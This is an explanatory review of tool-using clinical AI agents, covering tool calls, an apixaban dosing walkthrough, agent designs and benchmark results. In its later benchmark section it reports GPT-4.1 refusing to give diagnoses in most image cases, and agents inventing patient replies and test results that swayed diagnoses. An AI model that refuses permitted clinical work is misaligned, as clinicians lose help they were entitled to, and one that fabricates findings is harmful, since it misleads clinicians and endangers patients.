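# Tool-using clinical AI agents: how a toolbox changes the ways they fail, and how to test them

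## What is a tool-using clinical agent?

A tool-using clinical agent is a language model that works on a medical question or task by calling other software, such as literature search engines, drug databases, risk calculators, image-reading models or the hospital's patient record system. The language model chooses which program to call and with what inputs, processes the results, and decides when to stop. Researchers have built such agents to answer exam-style medical questions, retrieve laboratory results from patient records, and order tests and drugs in simulated hospital systems.

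Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by observing, acting through tools, and revising its next step based on the result. Ahn traces the term to computer science papers of the 1990s. Fluent or lengthy answers don't make a system an agent. Ahn places medical systems on a spectrum. At one end, a chatbot replies to a prompt using only its training. A system with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) first fetches text passages and adds them to the model's input. Next come models that call calculators and databases, followed by agents that plan and run a whole sequence of steps.

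How well these agents do depends heavily on the task. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, January 2025) gave models 300 short tasks in a simulated record system, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70%. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, May 2026) set 100 much longer tasks, which took an average of 27 tool calls each, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 46%. The tasks are too different for the two results to show a trend, and newer models have since replaced both top scorers.

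### The model and the tool call

A language model takes in text and continues it, one fragment of a word at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it stores what it learns in billions of numerical weights. These weights normally stop changing when training ends, so they don't contain last month's change to a drug label or a patient's blood result from this morning. The model can still produce a plausible answer about either, but a tool lets it look up the actual label or result.

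A tool call is a short structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, known as arguments. In a common format, a request for a patient's creatinine results would look roughly like this:

```json
{"name": "lab.search",
 "arguments": {"patient": "S1234567", "test": "creatinine"}}
```

The model only writes this text. As Ahn explains, a separate program, the harness, runs the request and adds the output to the model's input for the next step. Developers tell the model beforehand which tools exist and what arguments each one takes, usually in a machine-readable description called a schema. Xu (2026) points out in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, that the harness can check a proposed call against the schema before running it. This check catches a missing patient number but not a well-formed number that belongs to the wrong patient.

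The arguments can matter as much as the choice of tool. Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *ReflecTool*, show two agents answering the same question: is a small, well-differentiated liver cancer clinically an early cancer? Both agents searched the medical literature for the prognosis of such tumours, and both got back papers that didn't settle it. One agent then fell back on general knowledge and answered "maybe". The other added the words "clinically early cancer" to its query, found a study that addressed the question directly, and answered "no", which was correct. (The study's title was the question itself, word for word, so the search was easier than most clinical searches would be.)

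### The loop of acting and reading

Most agents choose an action, run it, read the output, and then either choose another action or stop. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave this cycle its usual name, *ReAct*, from "reasoning" and "acting". Their model, Google's PaLM-540B, had three actions for answering questions using Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page didn't exist. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string. "Finish" ended the task with an answer.

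Formally, at step $t$ the model has a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which lists every observation $o$ and action $a$ so far, and it picks its next action from a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of possible actions. Besides calling a tool, the model may write a "thought", a piece of reasoning that brings back no observation and simply joins the context. The formula also has a less welcome implication: a tool's output, once returned, stays in the context and can influence every later choice, whether or not it is true.

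In a comparison by Yao and colleagues, tools removed one kind of error and brought in others. They read 100 ReAct trajectories, meaning full sequences of steps from question to answer, and 100 from the same model reasoning without tools. Half of each set had ended in a wrong answer. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of the ReAct failures. But faulty reasoning rose from 16% of failures to 47% with ReAct, partly because the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of the ReAct failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. These are small samples from a 2022 model.

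Researchers dispute why ReAct prompts worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes their success on planning tasks to worked examples that closely resembled the problem, and finds no benefit from interleaving thought with action. This objection concerns the prompting method, and the loop is still used. Liu and colleagues run it through the function-calling interface that model providers now offer. At each turn, the model receives the task and the full history, may reason, and makes one or more tool calls. The harness runs the calls and appends their outputs to the history. The run ends when the model gives a final answer, the agent reaches a step limit, or a safeguard detects that the agent is stuck.

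### What is in the toolbox

ReflecTool has a fairly typical set of tools. Liao and colleagues built it for ClinicalAgent Bench, their collection of 18 medical tasks, and count 15 tools. Three of these (Plan, Think and Finish) are inner actions that call no outside software, and the other twelve are separate programs. ReflecTool draws on stored records of past successes to choose among tools.

| Tool | What the controller sends | What comes back |
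|---|---|---|
| Google Search | a search phrase | titles and abstracts of the first ten results |
| Medrag | a question or phrase | passages from PubMed, the StatPearls reference and medical textbooks |
| DrugBank | a drug name | description, indication, dosage and other fields |
| UMLS | a medical term | a definition and related concepts |
| HuatuoGPT | an image and a question | an answer in words, from a medical image model |
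| MedCaptioner | an image alone | a caption in five parts, from image type to lesion texture |
| MiniCPM | an image and a question | an answer in words, from a general-purpose image model |
| Calculator | an arithmetic expression | the result |
| DBManual | a question about a database | a description of its tables and columns |
| SQLCoder | a request in ordinary language | data from the patient database |
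| SpaCy | a passage of text | the medical terms in it |
| LongDocRAG | a question and uploaded files | the relevant passages |

Several of these tools are language models or contain one. SQLCoder uses the same model as the controller to translate a request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and can make up to three attempts if the database returns an error. HuatuoGPT and MiniCPM produce free text about an image. A tool's output can therefore be either a model's guess or a stored fact, and the controller receives both as text.

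Other clinical agents use image tools with narrower outputs. A classifier returns a label and usually a score, such as "pneumonia, 0.87". A segmenter returns a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an organ or a tumour.

Terminology services link the different names that clinicians and databases use for the same thing to shared codes. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, links terms across many vocabularies. RxNorm does this for drugs and connects brand names to ingredients. SNOMED CT covers diagnoses, findings and procedures, and LOINC covers laboratory tests and other measurements. An agent that works with records needs these codes constantly. In Jiang and colleagues' tasks, for example, the LOINC code for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, is 4548-4, and the code for serum potassium is 2823-3. Their prompts include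 the codes, on the assumption that hospital administrators would also supply them, but an agent without them would have to find them first.

Agents reach patient records by two main routes. One is SQL, which requires the agent to know how a particular hospital has laid out its tables. This is why ReflecTool includes a manual for each database. The other is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that the major commercial record systems support. FHIR divides a record into typed entries, such as an Observation for a laboratory result or vital sign, a Condition for a diagnosis, and a MedicationRequest for a drug order. With either route, the agent's context contains only the parts of the record that its queries have returned so far.

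### A dose question from start to finish

Suppose a clinician asks an agent what dose of Eliquis to give an 81-year-old patient who weighs 72 kg and has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heart rhythm. Eliquis is a brand name for apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that makes blood less likely to clot) that doctors prescribe to prevent strokes in such patients. The patient's record shows a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL today and 1.2 mg/dL a year ago. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

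1. The controller sends "Eliquis" to a terminology service such as RxNorm, which returns the ingredient, apixaban. Drug labels in machine-readable form carry the same link. The one from RemedyRepack (2025), a company that repackages medicines, pairs the brand name with the generic name and gives the active substance a code of its own.
2. The controller asks the record system for creatinine results. Two values come back with their dates, and the controller takes the newer one, 1.6 mg/dL.
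3. It looks up the dosing rule. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, which the US Food and Drug Administration last revised in April 2025, sets the usual dose in this condition at 5 mg twice daily. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of these characteristics: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more.
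4. The controller counts. The age meets its criterion, the weight doesn't, and today's creatinine does, which makes two.
5. It answers: 2.5 mg twice daily. A useful answer also gives the creatinine value, its date and the rule, so that the clinician can check it in a few seconds.

The three tool calls, their outputs and the final answer make up the trajectory. The creatinine is only 0.1 mg/dL over its threshold, and last year's creatinine value would have left the patient on the full dose. The lookup also has to return the right part of the label, because the dose for a clot in a deep vein or the lungs is different: 10 mg twice daily for seven days, then 5 mg twice daily, with no reduction for age, weight or creatinine.

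A careful agent would make a fourth call to look up the patient's current medicines. Some drugs, including ketoconazole, itraconazole and ritonavir, raise apixaban levels in the blood. According to the FDA label, patients who take one of these drugs should have a 5 mg or 10 mg dose of apixaban halved, and patients already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. If this patient were taking ritonavir, "2.5 mg twice daily" would follow the three-criteria rule correctly but still be poor advice.

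A model that answers the dose question without tools produces a single answer, which may be wrong. An agent can make an error at any step (the drug name, the date of the blood result, the rule or the count), and the later steps may then run correctly on a false input.

### Reading the record and changing it

None of the calls in the apixaban case changes the patient's record. If the clinician had also asked the agent to prescribe the drug, the agent would have made one more call to create a medication order, which would have changed the record. Liu and colleagues include this distinction in their definition of a task, where read actions leave the state of the record system unchanged and write actions modify it. In FHIR, the two usually correspond to different kinds of web request, GET for reading and POST for creating an entry. The PhysicianBench agents can use POST requests to order drugs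 and diagnostic tests, make referrals, book appointments and send messages to patients. MedAgentBench has nine functions, six that search and three that create an entry (a vital sign, a medication order or a procedure order).

The outputs also differ. A search returns the matching entries, and a write returns the new entry or a confirmation. The confirmation shows only that the server accepted the order, which could still be wrong.

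An agent can repeat a mistaken search with almost no consequence, but a mistaken order stays in the record, where a pharmacist or nurse may act on it before anyone notices the error. Xu therefore treats read-only queries as low-risk and irreversible writes as high-risk, and recommends stronger checks, human confirmation or an isolated test environment for high-impact actions. Ahn makes much the same distinction in clinical terms, separating an agent that picks among approved calculators from one that writes orders or changes a treatment plan, even if the same language model runs both.

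Liao and colleagues describe none of ReflecTool's twelve programs as changing a record. But a tool's name doesn't reliably show whether it can change one. SQL commands can alter and delete data as well as retrieve it, so whether an SQL tool can only read depends on the permissions of the database account it uses.

Test environments also differ in whether a write takes effect. PhysicianBench carries out each write on a record server set up for that one task, then checks what the agent has left there. MedAgentBench doesn't carry out writes. Restarting its server takes about 90 seconds, so Jiang and colleagues chose to send it only read requests. When an agent submits an order, their software checks that the text is in a readable format, reports success, and keeps the order for grading, but the order doesn't change what later searches return.

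## How are these agents organised?

In the apixaban case, one language model, the agent's controller, chose every tool, read every result and worked out the dose. Developers can also divide these jobs among several models, or between a model and ordinary rule-based software. The division affects which component chooses the tools, which reads their raw output, and whether any component checks that output before it reaches the answer.

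| Design | Where tool choice happens | What reads the raw output | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | in the controller, at every step | the controller | usually nothing |
| Planner, executor and verifier | mostly in the plan, before any call | the executor | the verifier, though some verifiers see only the plan |
| Orchestrator and workers | in the orchestrator, which picks a worker for each task | the worker | usually nothing |
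| Trained controller | in the controller, following patterns from its training | the controller | the controller, if its training covered conflicting outputs |

Real systems mix these designs, and reviewers sort them in other ways. For example, *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) divides the field into single-agent, multi-agent, knowledge-augmented and multimodal systems, and ReflecTool would fit three of these four categories.

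### One controller with all the tools

In this design, the model's input describes every tool, and the model chooses among them at each step. The apixaban agent worked this way, as does MedRAX, which runs a set of chest X-ray tools in a ReAct loop. According to *Agentic AI in medicine*, keeping planning and tool selection in one place is an advantage because it makes the agent's path relatively explicit.

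The drawback is that the controller, which chooses the tool, is also the only component that can check the result. If the terminology service had returned the wrong ingredient for Eliquis, only the controller could have caught the error. *EchoMERIT* (2026), which presents an agent for heart ultrasound, notes that agents without a dedicated verification layer largely accept raw tool outputs as correct.

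### ReflecTool's memory and its two checks

Liao and colleagues keep a single controller but add a memory and a check on each call. They write the set of possible actions as

$$A = A_T \cup A_I, \qquad A_I = \{\text{Plan}, \text{Think}, \text{Finish}\},$$

where $A_T$ contains the external tools. Thinking and finishing compete with the tools at every step, so calling no tool is just another option in the same set.

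Before the agent sees any test question, it practises on a small set of tasks with known answers:

1. The agent attempts a task, which gives a first trajectory $C_1$.
2. The model compares $C_1$ with the correct answer and writes a suggestion for improving it.
3. The agent tries again with the suggestion in its input, which gives $C_2$.
4. If $C_2$ ends in the correct answer, the system saves the task and $C_2$ in a long-term memory $M$. Otherwise it saves nothing.
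5. After a success, the model compares the two trajectories and writes advice on each action that appears in them. It merges this advice into a running set of notes for each tool. One note on the literature search tool, for instance, recommends cross-checking its results against other sources.

When a new question $q$ arrives, the system searches the memory for the most similar solved cases, $M(q)$, using a standard keyword-matching formula called BM25. The controller then draws its next action from

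$$a_{i+1} \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid c_i, X, M(q)),$$

where $c_i$ is the trajectory so far and $X$ is the task, including any image or file that comes with it.

A verifier, which is a language model with its own prompt, then uses the notes to review the proposed action. Liao and colleagues tried two versions. In iterative refinement, the verifier rewrites the action up to $n$ times and stops early if it returns the same action twice in a row. In candidate selection, the controller proposes $n$ actions and the verifier picks one.

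The difference matters when the controller has chosen the wrong tool. Suppose it proposes a web search for the apixaban dose when DrugBank would be better. Iterative refinement can improve the search phrase, but the verifier's prompt forbids changing the type of action. Candidate selection can switch to DrugBank if at least one proposal used it.

Liao and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used the 2024 model Qwen2-72B and 200 questions from each of five datasets.

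| Components present | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither memory nor checks | 52.37 |
| Memory only | 54.86 |
| Candidate selection and notes, no memory | 53.24 |
| Memory and candidate selection, no notes | 55.61 |
| Memory, notes and iterative refinement | 57.01 |
| Memory, notes and candidate selection | 60.28 |

Memory alone added about 2.5 points and candidate selection with notes added about 0.9, but the full combination added 7.9. Liao and colleagues attribute this to solved examples improving the controller's proposals, which gives the verifier better actions to pick from. The gain was very uneven across tasks. Scores on patient-database questions rose from 31.87 to 48.16, while scores on radiology image questions rose from 60.5 to 61.0, a difference of one question in 200.

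With more computation, the iterative refinement check did best at $n = 2$ and then got worse, while the candidate selection check kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

Liao and colleagues also counted blatant tool-choice errors, such as calling the SQL tool when the task had no database. These occurred in 4.03% of tasks with plain ReAct, 0.15% with iterative refinement and 0.08% with candidate selection. Refinement isn't supposed to change the tool, so its lower error rate probably comes mostly from the retrieved cases.

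Neither check establishes whether a tool's output is true. The verifier judges whether an action serves the task, so it could accept a well-formed DrugBank entry that gives the wrong dose. Liao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the memory. A trajectory can reach the right answer through faulty steps, and the system will still save it as an example to follow.

### A planner, an executor and a verifier

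In this design, a planner writes out the steps before any tool runs. For the apixaban question, the plan would list the lookups and then the step of counting the criteria. An executor makes the tool calls and reads the results, and a verifier checks part of the work.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark paper, prints the full instructions for one such verifier. Ordinary software first checks that every tool in the plan exists, that the number of tools suits the type of task, and that the patient's identifier is present. If the plan changes the record, it must also contain exactly one write action. A language model then judges the plan. If the plan fails, the planner receives the reason and tries again, up to three times per turn.

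All of this happens before the first tool call, so it can't catch a false tool output. It can also miss an incomplete plan. The rule for clinical reasoning tasks requires at least one tool, so an apixaban plan with no step for looking up the patient's other medicines would satisfy it, though the language model might still flag the omission.

A planner can also review its own work. ICUGuardian, the intensive-care system in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026), has a planner that drafts a monitoring plan from clinical guidelines and then criticises the draft. Other agents carry out the plan with different sets of tools. The agent that tracks the patient's state has five groups of tools, while the one that monitors the patient can only query the record, which leaves it fewer wrong tools to choose from.

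Researchers disagree about whether a language model is a good critic of another language model. *PathWISE* (2026), which turns clinical flowcharts for cancer into executable rules, argues that a learned critic can make the same errors as the model it checks. It uses a compiler as the critic instead, so if the model invents a SNOMED CT code, the rules fail to compile. *EchoMERIT* similarly uses fixed software to check citations, formulas and guideline rules against the standards of professional societies.

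Fixed checks give the same result every time, but they cover only what someone has written into them. For example, a compiler will accept a valid code for the wrong disease. In the apixaban case, a simple program could catch a counting mistake by recounting the three criteria and rejecting a dose that didn't match. But it would miss that the creatinine result was from last year unless it also checked the date.

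### An orchestrator and its workers

One way to connect multiple agents is to have an orchestrator receive the request, hand parts of it to other agents and merge their replies. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that 36% of clinical multi-agent studies used a supervising agent of this kind, 45% used pipelines in which each agent passes its output to the next, and 9% used voting.

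For the apixaban question, one worker might query the patient's record while another reads the drug label. The first worker sees both creatinine values and their dates, but the orchestrator may receive only "creatinine 1.6 mg/dL". If the worker picked last year's value by mistake, the orchestrator would have nothing to compare it with.

The best evidence for this design concerns workload. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave agents mixed batches of 5 to 80 tasks, which included retrieving a cancer abstract from PubMed, extracting fields from a discharge note, and calculating a dose. They compared a single agent that received the whole batch and all the tools with an orchestrator that chose a tool for each task and sent the task to a worker that had only that tool. They ran ten batches of each size with each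 of four models, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

| | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers, all models | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Single agent, all models | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Orchestrator and workers, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 91.4% |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 33.9% |

GPT-4.1-mini gives the cleanest comparison because many of the large single-agent batches with Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B failed early and returned no usable output, so the pooled figures may partly reflect crashed runs. With GPT-4.1-mini at 80 tasks, the single agent used 3.9 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), about 65 times the orchestrated system's 60,000. The orchestrated system was about three times slower at five tasks, but at 80 tasks the single agent took 2.7 times as long.

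Klang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model has in its context. A worker's context holds only the text for its own task, while the single agent's context fills up with other tasks and their outputs. This seems right, but it makes the experiment better evidence about crowded contexts than about teamwork. A hospital could presumably get much of the benefit by restarting the single agent for each task, which the study didn't test. Isolating the workers also doesn't explain why pooled accuracy still fell to 65.3%. Perhaps the orchestrator, which still has to handle the whole list, became the main source of errors in the smaller models.

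### Splitting up one patient's data

In *AgentRx*, Al Jorf and Shamout (2026) found that splitting the work among several agents often made predictions worse. They asked models to predict, from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, whether the patient would die in hospital and whether the stay would exceed seven days. The data came in four forms: a summary of the patient's history, a series of vital signs and other measurements, a chest X-ray, and radiology reports. A single agent received all four. In most of the multi-agent systems, agents either specialised in one form of data each or played different expert roles. None of these agents needed to call outside tools, so the study is about how to divide information, not how to choose tools.

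The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a system assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 4,925 test patients, the results for death in hospital were:

| System | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.756 |
| Specialists whose estimates are averaged | 0.748 |
| Specialists who debate | 0.631 |
| A lead agent that can create experts (meta-prompting) | 0.599 |
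| Workers who condense the measurements, then one final judge (Traj-CoA) | 0.762 |
| MedPatch, a conventional model trained for the task | 0.877 |

Averaging did about as well as the single agent, given the margins of error. Debate did much worse, but the Qwen agents hardly debated, because they agreed in the first round for every patient. Al Jorf and Shamout also report that single agents are better calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities are closer to the actual rates. This holds for Qwen's predictions of death, where the average gap was 0.023 for the single agent and 0.111 for averaging. But for length of stay, the gap was 0.411 for the single agent and 0.046 for averaging, so the calibration claim is weaker than the claim about debate.

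Klang and colleagues' result is compatible with Al Jorf and Shamout's because the two studies divided different things. Klang and colleagues divided unrelated tasks among workers, so each worker lost only irrelevant text. Al Jorf and Shamout divided a single patient's data, so an agent given only the X-ray has no information about the patient's falling blood pressure. If that agent passes on only a risk estimate, the other agents learn very little about what the X-ray showed. In Traj-CoA, the multi-agent system that did best, the final judge receives the other forms of data directly, along with the workers' account of the measurements.

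Lost information is only part of the explanation. Al Jorf and Shamout also ran a debate in which all four agents saw all the data, and the debate still did worse than a single agent. They suspect that agents add noise and defer to each other too readily. All their models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might debate better.

The apixaban question looks more like the second study. Its lookups can be done separately, but the dose depends on age, weight, creatinine and other medicines together, so one model should see all of them with their dates. A hospital with 80 such patients could still use a separate run for each patient.

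Other comparisons suggest that adding agents doesn't reliably improve results enough to justify the extra computation. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a benchmark of general-purpose clinical agents in which accuracy rose by 0.5 to 8.9%, which wasn't statistically significant, while token use rose 10- to 100-fold. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* reports better results from an orchestrator that looked for warning signs in written cases, but the gain was reliable only when the prompts also contained clinical guidelines. Without guidelines in its prompts, the multi-agent system didn't always beat a single model that had them.

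### Controllers trained to use tools

The controllers described so far learn about their tools from instructions and examples in the prompt. Developers can also train the model to use tools, which changes its weights. MMedAgent, an early example from 2024, is a fine-tuned controller that calls several specialised models to interpret medical images.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MEISSA*, trained a small model to decide when to use tools as well as how. Their controller, Meissa, has 4 billion parameters and learned from about 40,000 trajectories, which they collected in three stages:

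1. The untrained small model answered the training questions without tools. Its correct answers became examples of answering directly.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, tried the remaining questions, also without tools. Its correct answers became examples of better reasoning.
3. Gemini tried what was left with tools or other agents, and had up to eight attempts at each question. The successful trajectories became examples of acting.

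The small model's training thus included tool use mainly on questions that were hard to answer without tools. The model's toolbox for chest X-rays contained eight programs, including a classifier, a segmenter and a report generator. Chen and colleagues compared Meissa's own routing (its choice of which tool, if any, to call) with two fixed policies on ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 chest X-ray questions.

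| Policy | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never use tools | 54.2% | 1.2 s |
| Always use tools | 45.9% | 10.6 s |
| Meissa's own routing | 62.8% | 4.1 s |
| Best policy for each question, chosen with hindsight | 63.2% | 3.4 s |

Meissa answered 72% of the questions without using tools. Forcing it to use tools on every question made it less accurate than when it used none, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overlong contexts and occasional misleading tool outputs. Gemini 3 Flash with tools was still more accurate, at 72.7%, but it took 87 seconds per question and ran on outside servers, whereas Meissa can run inside a hospital.

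In a trained controller, the same model still picks the tool and reads the raw output, so any checking depends on what it has learned. Chen and colleagues show Meissa rejecting one tool's false report of a ventilator after two others disagreed, though they selected this example. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) describes a chest X-ray agent trained by reinforcement learning to decide which tools to believe when they conflict. The agent can consult several tools in one turn.

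### Connectors in the products of 2026

Commercial products now give general-purpose models many of the same tools, through what vendors usually call connectors or plugins. One connector can contain several tools.

Anthropic announced a set of connectors for healthcare in January 2026. Fortune (2026) lists connectors to the Medicare coverage database, the ICD-10 diagnosis codes, the US register of healthcare providers and PubMed. Anthropic's *CMS Coverage* page lists eight tools in the Medicare connector. Four of them run searches, including `search_ncds` for national coverage determinations and `search_lcds` for local ones. Another, `get_ncd`, retrieves a national determination. Claude, Anthropic's model, therefore has to make a routing decision even within one connector. If it searches only the national policies, it could miss a local policy that settles the question.

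OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes two features added in September. One brings records from Epic, a major hospital record system, into ChatGPT for Healthcare. The other is a plugin for nine official sources, including RxNorm, PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, Medicare coverage policies and DailyMed, which holds drug labels. Together they could supply every lookup in the apixaban question. Individual clinicians can install the plugin but can't connect patient records.

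ChatGPT also has a clinical search tool. OpenAI says it automatically selects suitable sources for each question, so the clinician doesn't choose the databases, and administrators control who can use it. Both companies emphasise human checking. In *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, Anthropic promises answers that users can trace to their source before acting. In its *ChatGPT for Clinicians* help page, OpenAI leaves verification and all care decisions to the clinician.

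In November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced computer-use agents, which operate other software through its ordinary screens. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, names the models as GPT-6 Astra and Luna and counts more than 20 new plugins. Computer use weakens one of the simpler safeguards, because a harness can check that a medication order has a patient number and a dose but can't check a mouse click for fields it doesn't have.

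In OpenAI's published results for the record connection, physicians gave 4,363 ratings of finished responses across 27 clinical uses and judged 99.1% of the responses safe. A safe response can still be incomplete or wrong, and the ratings don't measure how often ChatGPT searched the wrong source or misread what it retrieved.

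## When does a toolbox beat the model alone?

A toolbox helps most when it gives the model facts it couldn't otherwise have, such as a scan or a blood result. When the model already has the patient's details, the gains in published studies are much smaller, and sometimes negative. Researchers measure the gain by comparing an agent with the model alone, meaning the same language model without tools. The information given to the model alone varies a lot between studies, which explains much of their disagreement.

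### Twenty simulated cancer cases

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) reports a very large gain. The agent's controller was a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Its image tools were a vision model that wrote reports on CT and MRI scans, a segmenter (MedSAM) that outlined tumours so that the agent could measure them, and classifiers that looked for three genetic features in microscope slides. The agent could also query OncoKB (a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them), search PubMed and Google, and use a calculator. The system automatically searched about 6,800 guidelines and other medical documents before each final answer, but the agent decided when to use the other tools.

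The 20 patients were fictional, and most had cancers of the digestive system. Each case included a short history and one or two scan images, and the agent had to handle three or four subtasks. For one patient, the agent ran MedSAM on two scans from different dates, sent the two tumour areas to the calculator, and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14.

Ferber and colleagues listed 109 items that good answers should contain, such as a specific drug combination, and defined "completeness" as the share of those items that the answers covered. Four clinicians with expertise in oncology graded the answers by majority vote, and a tie counted as the worse grade.

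| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Completeness, GPT-4 alone | 30.3% |
| Completeness, agent | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |
| Required tool calls that the agent made successfully | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Correct statements | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Wrong statements, not harmful | 16 of 245 (6.5%) |
| Potentially harmful statements | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
| Citations that matched the agent's statement | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |

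The agent never made the other eight required calls. It also tried two unnecessary calls without the data they required, and both failed. Wrong and harmful statements together averaged about one per patient. Of the 63 faulty citations, 59 were irrelevant to the statement and four conflicted with it.

GPT-4 alone did badly largely because it couldn't open the images. In the examples that Ferber and colleagues print, it either replied that it couldn't solve the case and offered hypothetical answers, or guessed, for instance by assuming that the disease had progressed. It couldn't have worked out the tumour's size from medical knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can find and use missing information, but not that tools improve a model's judgement when the facts are the same. One could test that by giving GPT-4 alone a radiologist's report and the mutation results in words.

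The comparison also adds the images, searches and documents at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Ferber and colleagues graded GPT-4 without tools only for completeness, so we don't know whether the tools made its statements safer. They ran each case once, starting again if the model refused to answer. A radiologist had already picked the scan slices, and where the agent had to measure a tumour, the case description gave its location.

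The result depended heavily on which model controlled the tools. With the same tools, Meta's Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required calls and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%. Both often picked the right tool but left out arguments or gave wrong ones. Llama also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed, some of them for hallucinated tumours.

### What the model alone could see

*AI Agents in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review of 20 peer-reviewed studies from October 2022 to August 2025, found that every agent system was more accurate than its baseline model. For single agents that call tools, the median gain was 53 percentage points, close to Ferber and colleagues' 57. The reviewers couldn't pool the results statistically because the studies measured different things, and several studies used synthetic data. The uniformly positive results also raise concerns about publication bias,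 since researchers may be less likely to publish an agent that does worse than its baseline.

The gains were much smaller in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, February 2026). The study compared Meta's Llama-4 alone with Llama-4 as the controller of OpenManus, an open-source agent that can browse the web, run code and edit files.

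Some of the tests came from *AgentClinic*, a simulated clinic (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026). One language model plays the patient, another supplies examination and test results, and the model under test has 20 turns to ask for what it needs and reach a diagnosis. Llama-4 alone could question the same patient and order the same tests as the agent. In the text cases, the toolbox therefore added general knowledge from the web but no new facts about the patient.

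| Test | Llama-4 alone | Agent | Tokens, agent vs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, 214 exam cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 12 times |
| AgentClinic, 200 cases from hospital records | 21.0% | 27.5% | 15 times |
| AgentClinic, 120 cases with images on request | 30.0% | 29.2% | 12 times |
| MedAgentsBench, 862 hard medical questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 106 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 222 biology and medicine questions | 5.0% | 8.6% | 14 times |

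Only the MedAgentsBench gain was statistically significant. Even the nine-point gain on the exam cases wasn't all due to tools. The original OpenManus already had its tools but scored 48.1%, less than Llama-4 alone. A prompt that told it to act as a physician's assistant, with examples and warnings against making things up, raised the score to 56.5%. Further encouragement to use tools raised it to 60.3%, with the agent running about ten web searches per case.

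The same benchmark shows how a weak baseline can inflate an agent's apparent gain. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 diagnosed 1.4% of the exam cases. It gave no diagnosis in more than 90% of the image cases, and Liu, Carrero and colleagues attribute its poor results to internal safety restrictions. Measured against GPT-4.1 instead of Llama-4, the agent would appear to have gained 59 points.

They also checked the agents' reasoning by hand for two kinds of invention: assuming a patient's reply that never came, and making up a test result. The version with the most tool use did one or both in 205 of the 214 exam cases. A filter blocked 367 of its 461 inventions, but the rest influenced the diagnosis in 77 cases, or 36%. Accuracy in those cases didn't differ significantly from the others. Only the agents' inventions were counted, so we can't tell whether Llama-4 alone invents less.

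A more recent study returns to cancer treatment with a fairer baseline. de Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, took 72 real cases from a clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, and gave every system the same written summary, with the diagnosis, biomarkers and other details. The tools could search the web and PubMed and fetch full papers. Tools and greater autonomy had mixed effects, improving the recommendations in some settings and making them worse in others. The best system used Claude Opus 4.8, which could create its own subagents and passed its draft to a fact checker. It earned 0.594 of the available points, after deductions for undesirable advice. (A language model wrote the scoring criteria with the clinic's actual decisions in front of it, so the score partly measures agreement with one clinic.)

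The models in this study are also about two years newer than Ferber and colleagues' GPT-4, so the two studies differ in more than their baselines. But a summary that already contains the biomarkers leaves much less for tools to add.

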